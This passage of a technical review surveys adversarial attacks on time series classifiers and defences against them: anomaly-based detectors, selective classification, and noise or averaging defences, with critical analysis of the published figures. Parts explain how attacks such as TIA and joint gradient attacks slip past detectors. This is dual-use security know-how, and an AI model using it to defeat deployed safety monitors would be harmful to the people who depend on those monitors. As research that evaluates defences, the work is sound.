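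Abdu-Aguye and colleagues tested the detector on the attacked series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made against their ResNet in 2019. Its accuracy reached 97% on the best dataset, which is about as high as the settings allow. A detector with 10% false alarms cannot score above 95% on a test set that is half clean. One of the tests mixed clean, FGSM and BIM series in equal parts, which raises the maximum accuracy to 96.7%, but a detector that flagged everything would score 66.7% on that mixture.

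The detector also produced no usable measurements on 13 of the 85 datasets, possibly because sample entropy has no finite value when none of the longer stretches match and A is therefore zero.

### Recurrence plots

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar wanted to separate the perturbation from the underlying signal, so they turned each series into an image called a recurrence plot. The brightness at position (t, u) is the difference between the measurements at times t and u:

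R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

A repeating signal gives a regular pattern, and a perturbation shows up as small blemishes in it. The detector then processes the plot as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of the plot with standard image operations. "Opening" removes small bright spots, and "closing" fills small dark ones.
2. In all three plots, subtract the local average from each point and divide by the local contrast, so that small details stand out.
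3. Describe the values in each plot by the two parameters of a bell-shaped curve, which gives six numbers in total.
4. Pass the six numbers to a one-class SVM with the same settings as before.

Opening and closing should change a clean series little, so the three pairs of numbers keep their usual relation. When a series has been attacked, these operations remove or strengthen the distortions the attack added, and the pairs move further apart.

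This detector worked on all 85 datasets and ranked significantly better than the earlier one against FGSM and BIM. It also ranked better against PGD and a variant of BIM that carries momentum from step to step. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report these comparisons as average ranks, which show which detector was better but not how many attacks it missed. Computing its features was on average 3.65 times as fast as computing the earlier detector's, but slower on the longest series. A series of 2,709 points gives a plot with about 7.3 million entries.

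They also checked whether the detector can distinguish attacks from ordinary noise. On two datasets, they added random noise with the same energy as the perturbations and plotted the six features in two dimensions. The noisy series formed a separate group from both the clean and the attacked series. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar take this as proof that the method can tell noise from attacks. The features may well contain that information, but the one-class SVM only separates clean series from everything else. If noisy series lie far from the clean ones, the SVM will probably flag them too, and an operator would see the same alarm for a noisy cable as for an attack.

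In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left attackers who know about it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, to future work. Abdu-Aguye's later thesis, *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (2025), cites the "limitations of detection approaches" as the reason for moving on to methods that repair the input.

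### Detectors that learn from attacked series

Pialla and colleagues trained a small FCN on raw measurements to tell clean series from attacked ones. Each dataset contained an attacked copy of every clean series, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The network reached 61.99% on BIM, between 55% and 57% on Carlini–Wagner and two versions of GM, and 54.53% on their smooth attack, SGM. This order fits the idea that detectors respond to jagged patterns.

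The low scores do not show that these attacks are hard to detect in general. A dataset with 30 series would give the network only 48 to learn from, half of them attacked. Pialla and colleagues also note that a deeper model might do better. Kim and colleagues trained an SVM on clean and attacked series, using sample entropy and DFA as inputs, and it averaged about 82% on BIM. The two results come from different classifiers and selections of datasets, but a gap of 20 points suggests that well-chosen measures help when there is little data.

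*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) looks for attacks with two tests on the frequencies of a series. One uses a Fourier transform, which breaks the whole series down into waves of different frequencies. The other uses a wavelet transform, which also shows when each frequency occurs and is therefore better at finding short disturbances. Both tests flag any series that deviates more than nearly all of the clean training series.

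ReLATE+ assesses a whole dataset at once. It calculates the share of series that each of two tests flags and uses the higher one. It treats the data as clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked in between. It then uses this result to pick a classifier that withstood similar attacks on similar data.

Kocal and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of six multichannel datasets, and ReLATE+ correctly recognised 40 of the 42 combinations as fully attacked. Seven of the 40 mean little because they come from BasicMotions, where the Fourier test flagged every clean series, so ReLATE+ would have declared the data attacked even without an attack. Without BasicMotions, the result is 33 out of 35.

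Both failures involved DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to a series that changes its predicted class. On the gesture dataset NATOPS, ReLATE+ flagged 15.6% of the DeepFool series and 12.2% of the clean ones, a difference of six series out of 180. On the five datasets other than BasicMotions, it flagged 3.7% to 12.2% of the clean series.

Deciding about many series together makes a weak test more reliable, but an attacker who needs only one wrong label, and so alters very few series, would go unnoticed. Suppose that 7.5% of clean series are flagged, as on one of the six datasets. Even if every attacked series were flagged too, the attacker could alter almost 6% of the series before the share flagged reached 13%.

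### An attack that follows local trends

Kim and colleagues found that FGSM and BIM are easy to detect because of two features carried over from image research. First, both attacks limit the size of the change equally at every point, although a change that is hard to see in a steep part of a series is obvious in a flat part. In one example, BIM increased the local variance more than fivefold across most of a flat stretch. Second, both attacks change nearly every point, even though far fewer changes would be enough. An attack that limits the number of changed points misled the network by altering only four of 128. The SVM still detected it because those four changes were large enough to disturb the DFA.

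Kim and colleagues therefore designed the trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA) to avoid both problems. It penalises changes that are large relative to the surrounding part of the series, which helps preserve stretches with little variation. It also confines the changes to short intervals where the classifier is most sensitive. In the same example, TIA altered five neighbouring points and left both the sample entropy and the DFA at their original value of 0.08.

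The tests of TIA covered 55 UCR datasets and three kinds of network, at a budget of 0.1. The SVM took sample entropy and DFA at four window lengths as inputs. The first three columns of numbers give its accuracy in separating clean from attacked series, where chance is 0.50. The last three give the success rate of each attack after a detector filters the input.

| Network | Detection, FGSM | Detection, BIM | Detection, TIA | Success, FGSM | Success, BIM | Success, TIA |
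|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 6.07% | 7.16% | 41.15% |
| Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 6.17% | 16.19% | 52.86% |
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 6.36% | 15.32% | 44.41% |

The SVM's detection accuracy averaged about 0.87 for FGSM and 0.62 for TIA. If half of each test set was clean and the SVM wrongly flagged 10% of the clean series, these averages imply that it caught 84% of the FGSM series but only 34% of the TIA series. The averages may overstate its accuracy, because Kim and colleagues appear to have included only datasets on which it did better than chance.

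Detection accuracy also varied a lot between datasets. On OliveOil, Meat and Wine, which consist of smooth light spectra, accuracy against FGSM was at least 0.98 for all three networks. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200 it was between 0.50 and 0.68, and on PigArtPressure it never rose above 0.53. Smoothness doesn't fully explain the differences, since accuracy on the engine noise in FordA was between 0.85 and 0.99. The best-case figure of 97% from 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would do on a particular sensor.

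TIA is harder to detect than BIM mostly because it changes fewer points. For the convolutional network, adding only the penalty for large local changes to BIM lowered detection accuracy from 0.81 to 0.69. Adding only the choice of intervals lowered it to 0.65, and adding both lowered it to 0.64.

### What counts as getting past the detector

The success rates in the table need some care, because the published formula and its description do not agree. The formula is

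E[ f(x′) ≠ y | D(x′) = 1 ]

where D(x′) = 1 means that the detector lets the attacked series x′ through. The vertical bar makes this a conditional probability: among the series that get through, how many does the classifier mislabel? The text describes a joint event instead, in which an attacked series succeeds only if it both gets through and causes a wrong label.

The conditional and joint rates can differ greatly. Suppose the detector stops 90 of 100 attacked series, and the classifier mislabels eight of the remaining ten. The conditional rate is 80%, while the joint rate is 8%. An operator would care more about the joint rate, because it gives the share of attacks that do harm.

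The reported numbers fit the joint reading better. Several entries for FGSM are exactly zero on datasets where the SVM recognised nearly every attack. If no series gets past the detector, the joint rate is zero, but the conditional rate is undefined because its denominator is zero. On the joint reading, 53% of the TIA series got past the detector and received a wrong label from the convolutional network, against 6% for FGSM. The formula also counts series that the network would have mislabelled without any attack, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

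Kim and colleagues trained the detector behind these success rates on examples of FGSM, BIM and TIA, so unfamiliarity with TIA does not explain the detector's failure. A detector that uses other measures might do better, since TIA changes the series in ways that sample entropy and DFA may not capture. TIA does not use the detector's output, so stronger attacks are possible.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

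Ismail Fawaz warned in a 2020 thesis that most detectors of adversarial examples remain open to attacks designed to fool them. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on six UCR datasets with four kinds of network, including a transformer. They paired each classifier with a detector that used the same type of network, and trained the detector on attacks that grew weaker in steps of 20% so that it learned to notice both small and large changes.

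Sokerin and colleagues' attack repeats FGSM-like steps, each designed to raise the classifier's loss and make the series look more normal to the detector. The attacker therefore needs the gradients of both networks. They scored the attack on each aim as 1 minus the F1-score of the corresponding network, so higher values are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Classifier misled | Detector misled |
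|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM steps | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Both aims, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Both aims, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker lost about 0.12 on the classifier and gained 0.64 on the detector. With the harmonic mean, the attacker lost even less on the classifier. Together with TIA, these results are good evidence that detectors' success against FGSM and BIM depends on the attacker ignoring them.

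The exact numbers are less reliable. Sokerin and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point that gave the best combination of the two scores, which a real attacker could do only by checking against the same detector. Their update rule sets a step size but does not limit the total change, and 40 steps of the smallest size they tried could move a point by 0.2. The two scores are separate averages, so they do not show what share of series misled both networks.

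The approach worked poorly with the black-box attack SIMBA. Sokerin and colleagues think SIMBA's changes are so random that the detector cannot learn a pattern from them and therefore cannot guide the attack.

### Anomaly detectors as targets

*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) shows that FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.1 could mislead three existing anomaly detectors, designed to find faults in spacecraft, servers and similar systems. It discusses possible defences for such detectors but tests none. Some papers wrongly cite it as a proposal to defend classifiers with anomaly detection.

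One of the three detectors monitored the Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5. It predicted the next measurements and raised an alarm when the prediction error was too large. PGD increased the average error on one subsystem from 0.081 to 3.391, so the detector classified normal data as faulty. After Tariq and colleagues reported the problem, the developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system and took the system offline.

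Another detector had an F1-score of 0.999 on data from server machines. PGD lowered it to 0.665 when the attacker had full access, and to 0.749 when the attacker could only use a simpler substitute network. As with classifiers, hiding the parameters gave only limited protection.

These results are weaker evidence against using anomaly detection as a defence than they may seem. The satellite detector failed by raising too many alarms, which is a serious problem for an operator because real faults get lost among the false alarms. However, flagging every attacked series is what a defence against attacks should do. An attacked series that looks normal is a more worrying failure, and TIA and the attack by Sokerin and colleagues are better evidence of that.

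Certifying the detector would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues certify that no change within a certain distance can alter an anomaly detector's decision. This guarantee is useful for finding faults but works against finding attacks, because if a clean series counts as normal, so does every attacked version within the certified distance. An attack detector has to distinguish small harmful changes from small harmless ones, which is close to the task at which the classifier failed. A theorem in the next section makes this connection precise.

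### How many alarms are real?

Tests of detectors usually contain at least as many attacked series as clean ones. In a real system attacks should be much rarer, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of clean inputs. On a balanced test it would have an accuracy of 90%. Among a million real inputs, the counts would be:

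| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1,000 | 900 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,800 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms (about 0.9%) are real. A heart monitor that classified one recording a minute would raise about 144 false alarms a day, and its users would soon learn to ignore them.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

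share of alarms that are real = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in the example would increase the share of real alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Lowering the false alarm rate has a much larger effect:

| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
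| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

The detectors in this section have much higher false alarm rates than those in the bottom rows of the table. The one-class SVMs leave about 10% of clean training series outside their boundary by design. The lowest false alarm rate that Kocal and colleagues measured for ReLATE+ was 3.7%, and at that rate only about 2.7% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every attack. A developer can move the boundary outwards to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. Showing that a false alarm rate is as low as 0.01% takes tens of thousands of clean series, more than nearly all UCR datasets contain.

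The calculation treats each input separately, but an attacker who keeps altering the same signal is easier to notice. With the rates above, a run of 20 attacked series would cause about 18 alarms, and 20 clean ones would cause about two. If false alarms were independent, ten or more among 20 clean series would occur less than once in 100,000 runs, but in practice a loose electrode or a drifting sensor affects many recordings in a row. A run of alarms is therefore a good sign that something is wrong with the signal, but an engineer would still have to find out whether the cause is an attacker or a fault.

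## Does it help to let the classifier decline to answer?

A selective classifier gives a label only when the label seems reliable enough, and otherwise leaves the series to a person or a backup system. Unlike a detector, which should flag every attacked series, a selective classifier should answer any series that it labels correctly, attacked or not, and refuse clean series that it would get wrong. Refusing helps against attacks if most of the refused series would have received wrong labels. Experiments on images show that attackers can often make a classifier confident in a wrong label.

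### Coverage and risk

A selective classifier consists of a predictor f, which produces a label, and a rule g, which determines whether the system releases it. The idea goes back at least to work by Chow in 1970, which *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) cites. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = series answered / all series

risk = wrong answers / series answered

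The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The system releases the label only if the network's highest output probability is above a chosen value, such as 0.95. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it summarises the curve in one score. Such scores can favour models that are already accurate when they answer everything, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes about the closely related accuracy–coverage curve.

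The figures in this example are invented:

| Series | Confidence required | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean | none | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 1,000 clean | 0.8 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 10% |
| 1,000 clean | 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 attacked | 0.95 | 300 | 240 | 30% | 80% |

Of the 1,000 attacked series, the classifier declines to answer 700, mislabels 240 and labels only 60 correctly. It is therefore wrong on 80% of the series it answers, but on only 24% of all inputs. The second figure makes the defence look much better because it doesn't count refusals as errors, so a model that declined every input would have an error rate of 0%.

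A higher threshold might not help here. If the 240 wrong answers have higher confidence than the 60 right ones, raising the threshold removes the right answers first, and the risk increases towards 100%.

### Checking a label against a reconstruction

In the 2021 conference paper *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann replaced the confidence threshold with a learned check. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learns from normal data, it rebuilds unusual data poorly. Their system classifies both the original series and the rebuilt one, and answers only if the two labels agree.

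They wanted a safeguard against sensor faults such as noise, drift and delay, and did not test adversarial attacks. They tested classification on six public multichannel datasets of gestures, handwriting and speech movements. The table shows risk and coverage for clean series, series with added noise of standard deviation 0.75, and series with one channel reversed in time.

| Dataset (classes, channels) | Clean | Noise | One channel reversed |
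|---|---|---|---|
| Articulary Word Recognition (25, 9) | 1.5%, 91% | 1.5%, 89% | 1.6%, 82% |
| Cricket (12, 6) | 1.8%, 76% | 2.3%, 61% | 2.4%, 57% |
| ERing (6, 4) | 6.9%, 75% | 8.8%, 71% | 53.0%, 49% |
| UWave Gesture (8, 3) | 14.1%, 71% | 12.7%, 69% | 53.9%, 53% |
| Libras (15, 2) | 41.9%, 82% | 52.5%, 55% | 68.5%, 72% |
| Pen Digits (10, 2) | 16.7%, 90% | 42.0%, 45% | 72.6%, 60% |

Kühne and colleagues also tried refusing any series that the autoencoder rebuilt less accurately than it had rebuilt 90% of the training series. At this noise level, that rule refused every series in all six datasets. Comparing labels let the system keep answering, with almost no extra errors on the first two datasets. On Pen Digits, however, 42% of the answers were wrong, so refusing everything might have been safer.

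The reversed channel is more worrying for security. On Pen Digits, the system answered 60% of the altered series and got 73% of those answers wrong, so about 43% of all inputs received a wrong label that had passed the check. An attacker would look for changes that lead to the same wrong label before and after reconstruction. The method also needs several classes, because with only two, wrong labels often agree by chance. Kühne and colleagues set the minimum at six, which excludes tasks that only separate faulty machines from healthy ones.

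Their one test on a machine involved predicting a temperature instead of a class. They used simulated data from a catalyst that cleans exhaust gas, and took the gap between the two predictions as an estimate of the error. The estimate was about as accurate with noisy inputs as with clean ones, but its average inaccuracy doubled when one input arrived two seconds late.

### Ways around the rule

An attacker can beat a confidence threshold by continuing to alter the series after the label has changed. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low, so a threshold catches many of them. PGD keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, which often produces a confident error. The Carlini–Wagner attack can do the same when its confidence parameter κ is large. Good results against minimal changes alone are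 therefore weak evidence that a selective classifier is robust.

More complicated rejection rules require an attack on the predictor and the rule together. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) studied a rule that checks whether the label is stable. The defence runs its own short PGD attack on each input, within a small radius, and refuses to answer if the label changes.

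Suppose the attacker's budget is 0.1, the radius of the check is 0.025, and every clean series is correctly labelled and at least 0.075 from the boundary. A change of less than 0.05 leaves the series more than 0.025 from the boundary, so the system answers correctly. A larger change can take the series at most 0.025 past the boundary, where the check refuses it. No attack within the budget therefore produces a wrong answer. But this guarantee requires the check to find every change of label within its radius, and PGD can miss one.

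To test the defence, Chen and colleagues searched for inputs that received the same wrong label, with high confidence, both before and after the defence's own PGD search. The PGD search has no simple gradient, so they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They also tried other attacks and counted a success if any of them worked.

Attackers may also want refusals instead of wrong answers. Lowering the classifier's confidence is enough to silence a system with a threshold, and a heart monitor that refuses every recording is useless even though it makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore give each refusal a cost and measure

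loss = average over inputs of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of c(δ)

Here c(δ) is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, 0 if it gives the right one, and a value between 0 and 1 if it refuses. If c(δ) is 1 for every refusal, refusing cannot reduce the loss, because a guess would do at least as well. If c(δ) is 0 for refusing attacked inputs, a system can score well by refusing anything slightly unusual.

Chen and colleagues penalise refusals less as the attacker's change to the input grows, since inputs with small changes should be easy to classify correctly. This may not suit a monitoring system. A nurse who has to repeat a recording loses the same time whether the attacker changed it by 0.01 or by 0.1, so a fixed penalty per refusal would often be more realistic.

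### Combining refusals with adversarial training

Adversarial training can make confident errors rarer, which should make refusals more useful. Kühne and Gühmann combined adversarial training with refusal in 2022 to defend time series classifiers. Dong and colleagues list their method among the few defences in the field, but give no figures for its accuracy or coverage. The best evidence on combining the two comes from image classifiers.

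Chen and colleagues compared three ways to let a classifier decline to answer. One adds a confidence threshold to an adversarially trained network, and another adds the stability check. The third, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains the network to have low confidence on attacked inputs so that a threshold will reject them. Stutz (2022) reports in a thesis that CCAT rejects adversarial examples.

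The table gives the share of test images that the system got wrong under attack, or that it got wrong or refused without one. It does not count refusals of attacked images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. The larger budget for each dataset exceeds the one used in training.

| Defence | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
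| Adversarial training, threshold | 8.4% | 100% | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 16.8% | 24.5% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training, stability check | 3.9% | 9.6% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

The threshold gave no protection on MNIST once the attacker went beyond the training budget. CCAT did much better there, but largely by refusing to classify. For 99.3% of the MNIST images, the attacks found a change of 0.02 or less that made CCAT refuse to classify the image. The stability check had the lowest error in every column, but on CIFAR-10 it failed on 43% of images at the training budget and 83% at twice that budget.

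A network can also become more accurate under attack without getting better at recognising its own errors, so robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well its refusals will work. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing versions of adversarial training on images, using AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. One newer method raised average accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images from 68.05% to 69.90% but slightly worsened the risk–coverage score, from 7.85 to 8.00. Another newer method improved both measures.

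To keep the risk (the error rate on the images they answered) at 5% under AutoAttack, three of the strongest methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the images. They labelled 50% to 55% of the attacked images correctly, so they could have answered more than half at the same risk if their confidence scores had ranked every correct label above every wrong one.

Sournac and colleagues propose a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. The system adds 1 to each amount, then converts the totals into probabilities. With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a third. With 8 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, that class gets 9/11, or 82%. Training penalises changes in the logarithms of these totals when an attack alters the input. The method's average accuracy was 71.84%, compared with 70.29% for the best existing method, and its risk–coverage score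 was 6.52, compared with 7.68 (lower is better). The main tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which are designed to cause wrong labels and do not target the rule for refusing, so an adaptive attack could reduce the advantage.

### Why refusing is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to refuse a suspicious series than to label it correctly. Suppose a system labels a clean series correctly and, for every change up to ε, either gives the right label or refuses. One can then build a classifier that never refuses and labels that series correctly under every change up to ε/2.

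The new classifier handles a received series x′ in two steps:

1. Run the original system on x′. If it answers, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search for any series z within ε/2 of x′ that it does answer, and return the label of z.

To see why this works, let x be the clean series and x′ the attacked one. The attacker moved x by at most ε/2, so x lies within the search area. The original system labels x rather than declining, so there is at least one series for the search to find. Any series z the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so z is within ε of x. The original system gives no wrong answers within ε of x, so its label for z is correct.

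The second step may take an impractical amount of computing, because the search must find an answered series whenever one exists. The new classifier is of little practical use, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers today more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a very high score for a detector would imply a breakthrough in classification that its inventors never claimed, so the score is more likely the result of a weak test.

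For example, one image detector's claimed robust accuracy was at least 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, counting refusals of attacked images as successes. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that budget. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

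The same check works for time series. A detector's test results first have to be converted into a robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with refusals ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − share of attacks missed − clean error

With hypothetical rates of 5%, 5% and 10%, this gives at least 80%. If the detector achieved this against every attack with a budget of 0.2, it would imply that a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 exists. In Han's tests on the UCR archive, an adversarially trained InceptionTime reached only 53.8% under PGD at the 0.1 budget, so such a claim would need to be tested with a much stronger attack on the detector.

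Useful detectors are still possible under the theorem. A system that can refuse could withstand changes twice as large as those withstood by a classifier that must always answer, which could matter a great deal in practice. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust with refusals at ε. The system refuses whenever some series within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. The stability check is based on this rule, which can also make the system refuse clean series near a boundary. The theorem does not apply to a detector that only has to catch a known, limited set of attacks.

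The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one series to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances obey it, but DTW does not. For example, if DTW adds up absolute differences, the series (0, 0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 1, 0), which is at distance 0 from (0, 1, 1, 0) because DTW can stretch the single 1 to match both 1s. Yet the direct distance from the first series to the third is 2. Tramèr's theorem therefore does not show whether refusing is much easier than classifying when an attacker can stretch a series in time.

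## Can noise, masking or filtering replace adversarial training?

Some defences alter a series before the network classifies it, by adding noise, hiding some of the measurements or smoothing the curve. This needs far less computing than adversarial training. In Han's tests on the UCR archive, averaging the predictions of six networks, five of which altered their input, beat adversarial training under five of six attacks. However, those attacks may have been too weak to test the defences properly, and researchers have broken similar image defences with attacks designed for them.

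### How an alteration can remove a perturbation

A perturbation works because many small changes all push the score in the same direction, and altering the series can break up this pattern. In the four-point example from the first section, FGSM turned the series 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 into 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0. Averaging each pair of neighbouring points removes the perturbation, because both versions become 0.15, 0.05, −0.05.

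The filter also removes any real signal with the same shape as the perturbation. The four-point classifier relied on differences between neighbouring points, so its developers would have to train a new one on the averages. An attacker could then use a smoother perturbation, since raising all four points by 0.1 raises every average by 0.1. Longer filters also let smooth perturbations through. A plain average over ten points cancels a sawtooth that alternates at every point, but keeps about 98% of the height of a wave that repeats every 100 points.

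An adversarial perturbation can move a classifier's score much further than random noise with more energy. If a linear classifier has n weights of size m, a perturbation that changes every point by ε in the most damaging direction moves the score by ε · m · n. Noise with standard deviation σ typically moves it by about σ · m · √n, because the random changes partly cancel. With 500 points, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the perturbation moves the score about seven times as far as the noise, although the noise has nine times as much energy. Noise therefore probably helps mostly through training rather than by drowning out the perturbation, since a network that must label noisy series correctly learns to rely less on fine detail.

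Fresh randomness might also make attacks harder. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) argued that the attacker must find one perturbation that works across the range of altered inputs, which is harder than misleading the network on a single input.

### Five alterations and an average of six networks

Han placed each of five alterations in front of InceptionTime and trained the network with it.

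| Alteration | Effect on the series | Clean accuracy | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.823 | |
| Jitter | Adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to about three quarters of the points | 0.773 | 7% |
| RandomZero | Sets about half of the points to zero | 0.779 | 6% |
| SegmentZero | Sets random short stretches to zero, with a total length of a quarter of the series | 0.752 | 14% |
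| Gaussian noise | Adds noise of standard deviation 0.3 to every point | 0.759 | 7% |
| Smoothing | Replaces each point with a weighted average over ten points | 0.813 | 13% |

Every alteration lowered clean accuracy. Smoothing, the only one without randomness, lowered it least. Han does not report robust accuracy for each alteration separately, so it is unclear which of them protect the network.

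Han then combined the five alterations in two ways. Shuffle Defence uses one network and picks one of the alterations, or none, at random each time the network runs. Average Defence trains six networks, one for each alteration and one without any, and averages their outputs. The next table compares both defences with adversarial training and defensive distillation, under attacks that could change each point by up to 0.1.

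| | Undefended | Adversarial training | Distillation | Shuffle Defence | Average Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.823 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.621 | 0.839 |
| FGSM | 0.486 | 0.579 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.629 |
| BIM | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.483 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| PGD | 0.437 | 0.538 | 0.457 | 0.543 | 0.559 |
| GM | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.561 |
| SWAP | 0.463 | 0.509 | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.581 |
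| Carlini–Wagner | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| Training time (undefended = 1) | 1 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

Training Average Defence took 29% as long as adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was higher than the undefended network's. Its training time is the sum of six separate training runs. In use, it runs six networks for every series instead of one. Han does not measure this extra computation, which could matter on a small medical device.

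Average Defence was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD, but it was already 3.2 points ahead on clean series. PGD reduced the accuracy of both by a third, so Average Defence was no less sensitive to the attack.

Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy even when none of them alters its input. Han did not test an average of six ordinary networks, so the alterations may have contributed little. Testing one would settle this, and the six networks would take about as long to train as Average Defence.

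On an 18-layer ResNet and some of the datasets, Average Defence beat adversarial training under all six attacks, by 2.4 to 7.7 points. Its lead on clean series was 5.6 points, larger than under any attack except SWAP. Shuffle Defence did badly on this network. Its accuracy was 0.618 on clean series and 0.481 under PGD, while the undefended ResNet scored 0.807 and 0.495.

### What the proof assumes

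Han also presents a proof that altering the input makes a network less sensitive to gradient attacks. When the perturbation δ is small, the network's output changes by about g · δ, where g is the gradient for the current random alteration. Han assumes that the attacker chose δ using the gradient g′ from an earlier alteration. The change in output is then proportional to

g · g′ = ‖g‖ · ‖g′‖ · cos θ

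where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Without an alteration, the gradients are identical and cos θ is 1. With two different random alterations, the gradients point in different directions, cos θ is smaller, and the perturbation has less effect.

This argument fails if the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. When RandomZero is applied before a linear classifier, the gradient from one draw contains only about half of the weights, but the average over many draws contains every weight at half its value. This average has the same signs as the original gradient, so FGSM produces the same perturbation as without the defence. RandomZero also halves the scores of the clean and attacked series on average, which does not change their signs.

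The argument does not apply to smoothing, because smoothing works the same way every time. Han adds that the alteration itself may turn the perturbation away from the direction that does the most harm. But a white-box attacker can compute the gradient through both the alteration and the network. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* did this with scaling and padding.

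Han does not mention such averaging, but PGD's 1,000 steps may have had part of the same effect if each step used a new random draw. With RandomZero and a linear classifier, each point would move in about 500 of the steps, more than enough to reach the limit of 0.1. In a deep network, a single draw can also give the gradient the wrong sign, so many small steps are a less reliable substitute for averaging.

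In the image tests of *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), random alterations gave strong protection against an ordinary attack but gave no protection against an attack that averaged its gradients. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated all three randomised image defences it tested.

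A second proof shows that if the six networks' outputs each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/6 when the outputs vary independently and σ² when they always vary together. The real value lies in between, which helps explain the higher clean accuracy. But averaging does not cancel an error that all six networks share, and an attacker tries to cause one by pushing their outputs towards the same wrong label.

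A fair attack on Average Defence would therefore use the gradient of the averaged output. Han does not state that the attacks did this. If they used the gradient of only one network, the other five were tested on series made to fool a different network, and the result of 0.559 would overstate the defence's strength. Han has published the code, so other researchers could run the stronger attack.

### What distillation reveals about the attacks

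Defensive distillation makes a network's output probabilities less extreme by dividing its raw scores z by a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two labels have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a probability of 99.995% at T = 1 but 73% at T = 10, the value Han used. A second network is then trained with the first network's softened probabilities as labels.

In standard defensive distillation, the second network is also trained at the high temperature, then used at T = 1. For it to give a label 99% probability at T = 10, the gap between the two labels' scores must be about 46. At T = 1, the same gap leaves the other label with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The gradient of the loss is then almost zero, which is a form of gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation on images by 2017, as Han acknowledges.

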